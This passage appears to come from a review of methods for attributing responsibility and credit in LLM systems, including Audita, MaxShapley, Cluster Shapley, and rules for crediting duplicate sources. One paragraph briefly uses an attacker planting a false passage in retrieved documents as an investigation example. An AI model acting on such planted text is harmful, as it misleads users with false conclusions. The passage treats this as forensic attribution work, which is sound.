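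An agent can be a cause without being at fault, so Audita also checks whether each agent broke a duty that the operator had registered. The main test used a team of agents (a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier) that solved school mathematics problems. Du and Chen introduced faults and measured the total difference between the agents' reported and true responsibility.

| Method | Responsibility error |
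|---|---|
| Language model asked to name the culprit | 0.589 |
| Counterfactual test of one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita with duties, given the correct answer | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties, without the correct answer | 0.159 |

The comparison favors causal grades less than it first appears to. Without duties, Audita does no better than testing one step at a time and much worse than the Shapley value. The true responsibilities come from the same degrees and duties that Audita uses, so its advantage mostly shows that using duties helps when the standard includes them. On the smallest of three models, the Shapley value had a lower error than the full system (0.041 against 0.111).

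The separate benchmark of simulated robot accidents gives clearer evidence about redundancy. When two commands were each sufficient to cause an accident, testing one step at a time gave each a responsibility of 0 instead of 1/2, an error of 1. In 300 accidents with no culprit, Audita assigned no blame, whereas language models named a culprit every time, even though the prompt allowed the answer "none".

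An investigator often needs to distinguish between documents that contributed to a wrong answer and documents that are themselves false. Suppose an attacker plants the false statement that Alice is taller than Bob, and the model combines it with a true passage about Bob and Charlie. Both passages have a responsibility of 1 for the wrong conclusion, but only the attacker's is false. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, similarly treats causation, legal responsibility and final liability as separate issues in law.

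### Paying for each point in an answer

Payment is a pressing issue for publishers because fewer people visit their sites when a search engine answers directly. *MaxShapley*, which presents a method for dividing credit for an answer, cites an estimate that clicks on ordinary search results were 62% lower when Google showed an AI Overview.

1. A language model splits the answer into key points.
2. It scores how well each source supports each point, from 0 to 1.
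3. The value of a set of sources for a point is the highest support score in the set. The total value is a weighted sum over the points.
4. The algorithm computes exact Shapley values for each point and adds them up with the same weights.

Calculating the Shapley values takes no further model runs. Suppose two sources support a point with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. Both cover the first 0.6 of support, so each gets 0.3. Only the stronger source covers the remaining 0.3, so it gets all of that. The credits are then 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to the best score of 0.9. With more sources, the algorithm sorts the scores and, starting from zero, splits each increase from one score to the next equally among the sources that reach the higher score.

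This form has no place for a point that needs two sources jointly. If sources a and b support a point with scores s_a and s_b, their interaction is

max(s_a, s_b) − s_a − s_b = −min(s_a, s_b)

This is never positive, so the method can represent redundancy but not joint need. For example, the point "Alice is taller than Charlie" needs both height passages. If each passage scores 0 for it, neither gets credit. If each scores 0.5, having both is worth no more than having one, and they split the 0.5 equally, as if they were duplicates.

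The method can still credit both passages if the key points are the separate facts behind the conclusion. If "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" are equally weighted points, each passage receives 1/2 of the credit, the same as its Shapley value in the unanimity game. Whether the method credits passages that are jointly needed therefore depends on how the language model divides the answer into key points.

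The researchers tested *MaxShapley* on 295 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and MS MARCO, with six candidate sources each. They compared its top sources with the sources humans had labeled relevant, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of sources in both lists divided by the number in either. On MuSiQue, the method scored 0.88 with GPT-4.1 nano. It used 5.4% of the tokens needed for exact Shapley values. Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as *MaxShapley* for a similar score.

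On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, the method agreed with the human labels better than exact Shapley values did. One likely reason is that exact values depend on a language model's grades for whole answers, and those grades can be erratic. In one example, two answers with the same meaning received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0. These comparisons test whether the right sources rank highest, but not whether each source gets a fair amount of credit, because the relevance labels are only yes or no.

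The scores also measure how well a document supports the answer rather than whether the answer depends on it, so a publisher can earn credit for a fact that the model recalled from training. That may be acceptable for payment, if the aim is to reward good evidence, but it makes the method unsuitable for finding out why a model gave an answer.

### Paying groups of similar documents

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, instead measure how the quality of an answer changes when documents are missing. Their method, Cluster Shapley, reduces the computation needed by grouping documents with similar content. It represents each document as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and groups those whose embeddings are within a chosen distance of each other. It then computes a Shapley value for each group as if it were a single source, and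 divides that value equally among the group's documents.

The test of Cluster Shapley used Amazon reviews, with two questions about each of 24 products and eight reviews per question. GPT-4o summarized the reviews and graded each summary from 0 to 10 for how much information it covered. Computing exact Shapley values took 255 summaries per question, each graded four times, and cost about $1.30. In one example, grouping eight reviews of a game controller into six clusters cut the number of summaries to 63. Two reviews that praised the price without giving details had exact values of 0.59 and 0.53, and Cluster Shapley gave both 0.58.

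| Method | Mean absolute error | Mean percentage error | Share of the exact method's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 158% | 0% |
| Shares by relevance to the question | 0.34 | 32% | 0% |
| Cluster Shapley, very broad groups | 0.23 | 26% | 2% |
| Cluster Shapley, narrower groups | 0.09 | 12% | 60% |

Ye and Yoganarasimhan emphasize the percentage errors, which make equal shares look far worse than relevance weighting. In absolute terms, both rules are off by about the same amount, roughly 30% of the average review's value of 1.08 points. Equal shares probably have such a large percentage error because they give too much credit to reviews with a true value close to zero.

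Cluster Shapley makes no assumption about how the groups combine, so unlike *MaxShapley*, it can represent cases where an output needs several groups together. However, the computation needed to find the groups' exact values still doubles with each additional group. The two methods' results are not directly comparable because the studies measured accuracy differently. Both used exact Shapley values as the standard, but the *MaxShapley* researchers checked only how the sources were ranked, while Ye and Yoganarasimhan measured errors in the amount of credit.

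### How much should duplicates earn?

Suppose an answer is worth 1. The table shows the credit that each of three rules would give to m duplicates, and to m sources that the answer needs jointly, where m is at least 2.

| Rule | Each duplicate | All duplicates | Each jointly needed source | All jointly needed sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the value (Shapley) | 1/m | 1 | 1/m | 1 |
| Pay every cause in full (NESS) | 1 | m | 1 | m |
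| Pay only for what the others can't supply (leave-one-out) | 0 | 0 | 1 | m |

Of the three rules, only splitting always stays within the budget. Ye and Yoganarasimhan also argue that it encourages original work, because a document that repeats what many others contain earns little. But the newspaper that uncovered a story loses as much as each website that rewrote it, since v is the same for both.

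Splitting credit can also reward copying. If two publishers supply the same fact, each earns 1/2, but if one posts it twice, its share rises to 2/3. *MaxShapley* has the same weakness. In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, a second copy of the stronger source would raise its owner's total from 0.6 to 0.7 and reduce the other publisher's credit from 0.3 to 0.2.

Cluster Shapley can remove the reward for posting the same document twice if it puts one publisher's two copies in one group and the other publisher's document in another. Each group then earns 1/2, and each copy gets 1/4. Exact Shapley values would give each document 1/3, so by that standard these shares are an error. If all three documents fall into one group, each gets 1/3 and the reward returns, so grouping by owner would be more reliable than grouping by content alone.

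Giving every duplicate full responsibility makes the most sense in an investigation. If five planted passages each suffice for a wrong answer, a score of 1/5 understates how dangerous each one is. But paying all five in full would cost five times the value of the answer and reward every further copy. Scaling the payments to fit the budget would bring back the equal split. Chockler and Halpern's degrees also become 1/m in both games once we scale them to add up to 1.

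Paying only for unique information suits a company deciding whether to license one more source when it already has all the others. It fails as a general measure of value. Ye and Yoganarasimhan point out that two identical documents would each score zero, and a company that dropped both for that reason could lose all the information they contained. RISE has the same problem.

Independent confirmation deserves more credit than an exact copy because it makes a fact more certain. The appendix of *MaxShapley* proposes multiplying the value of a point by 1 + λ(t − 1) when t sources support it equally, with λ between 0 and 1. Two equally good sources with full support then receive (1 + λ)/2 each, which is 0.5 when λ is 0, 0.75 when λ is 0.5, and full credit when λ is 1. The researchers warn that a higher λ would also reward syndicated articles and light rewrites, so a company would have to remove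 those first. Identifying them requires knowing where each publisher got its information, which neither deletion tests nor similarity scores can establish.
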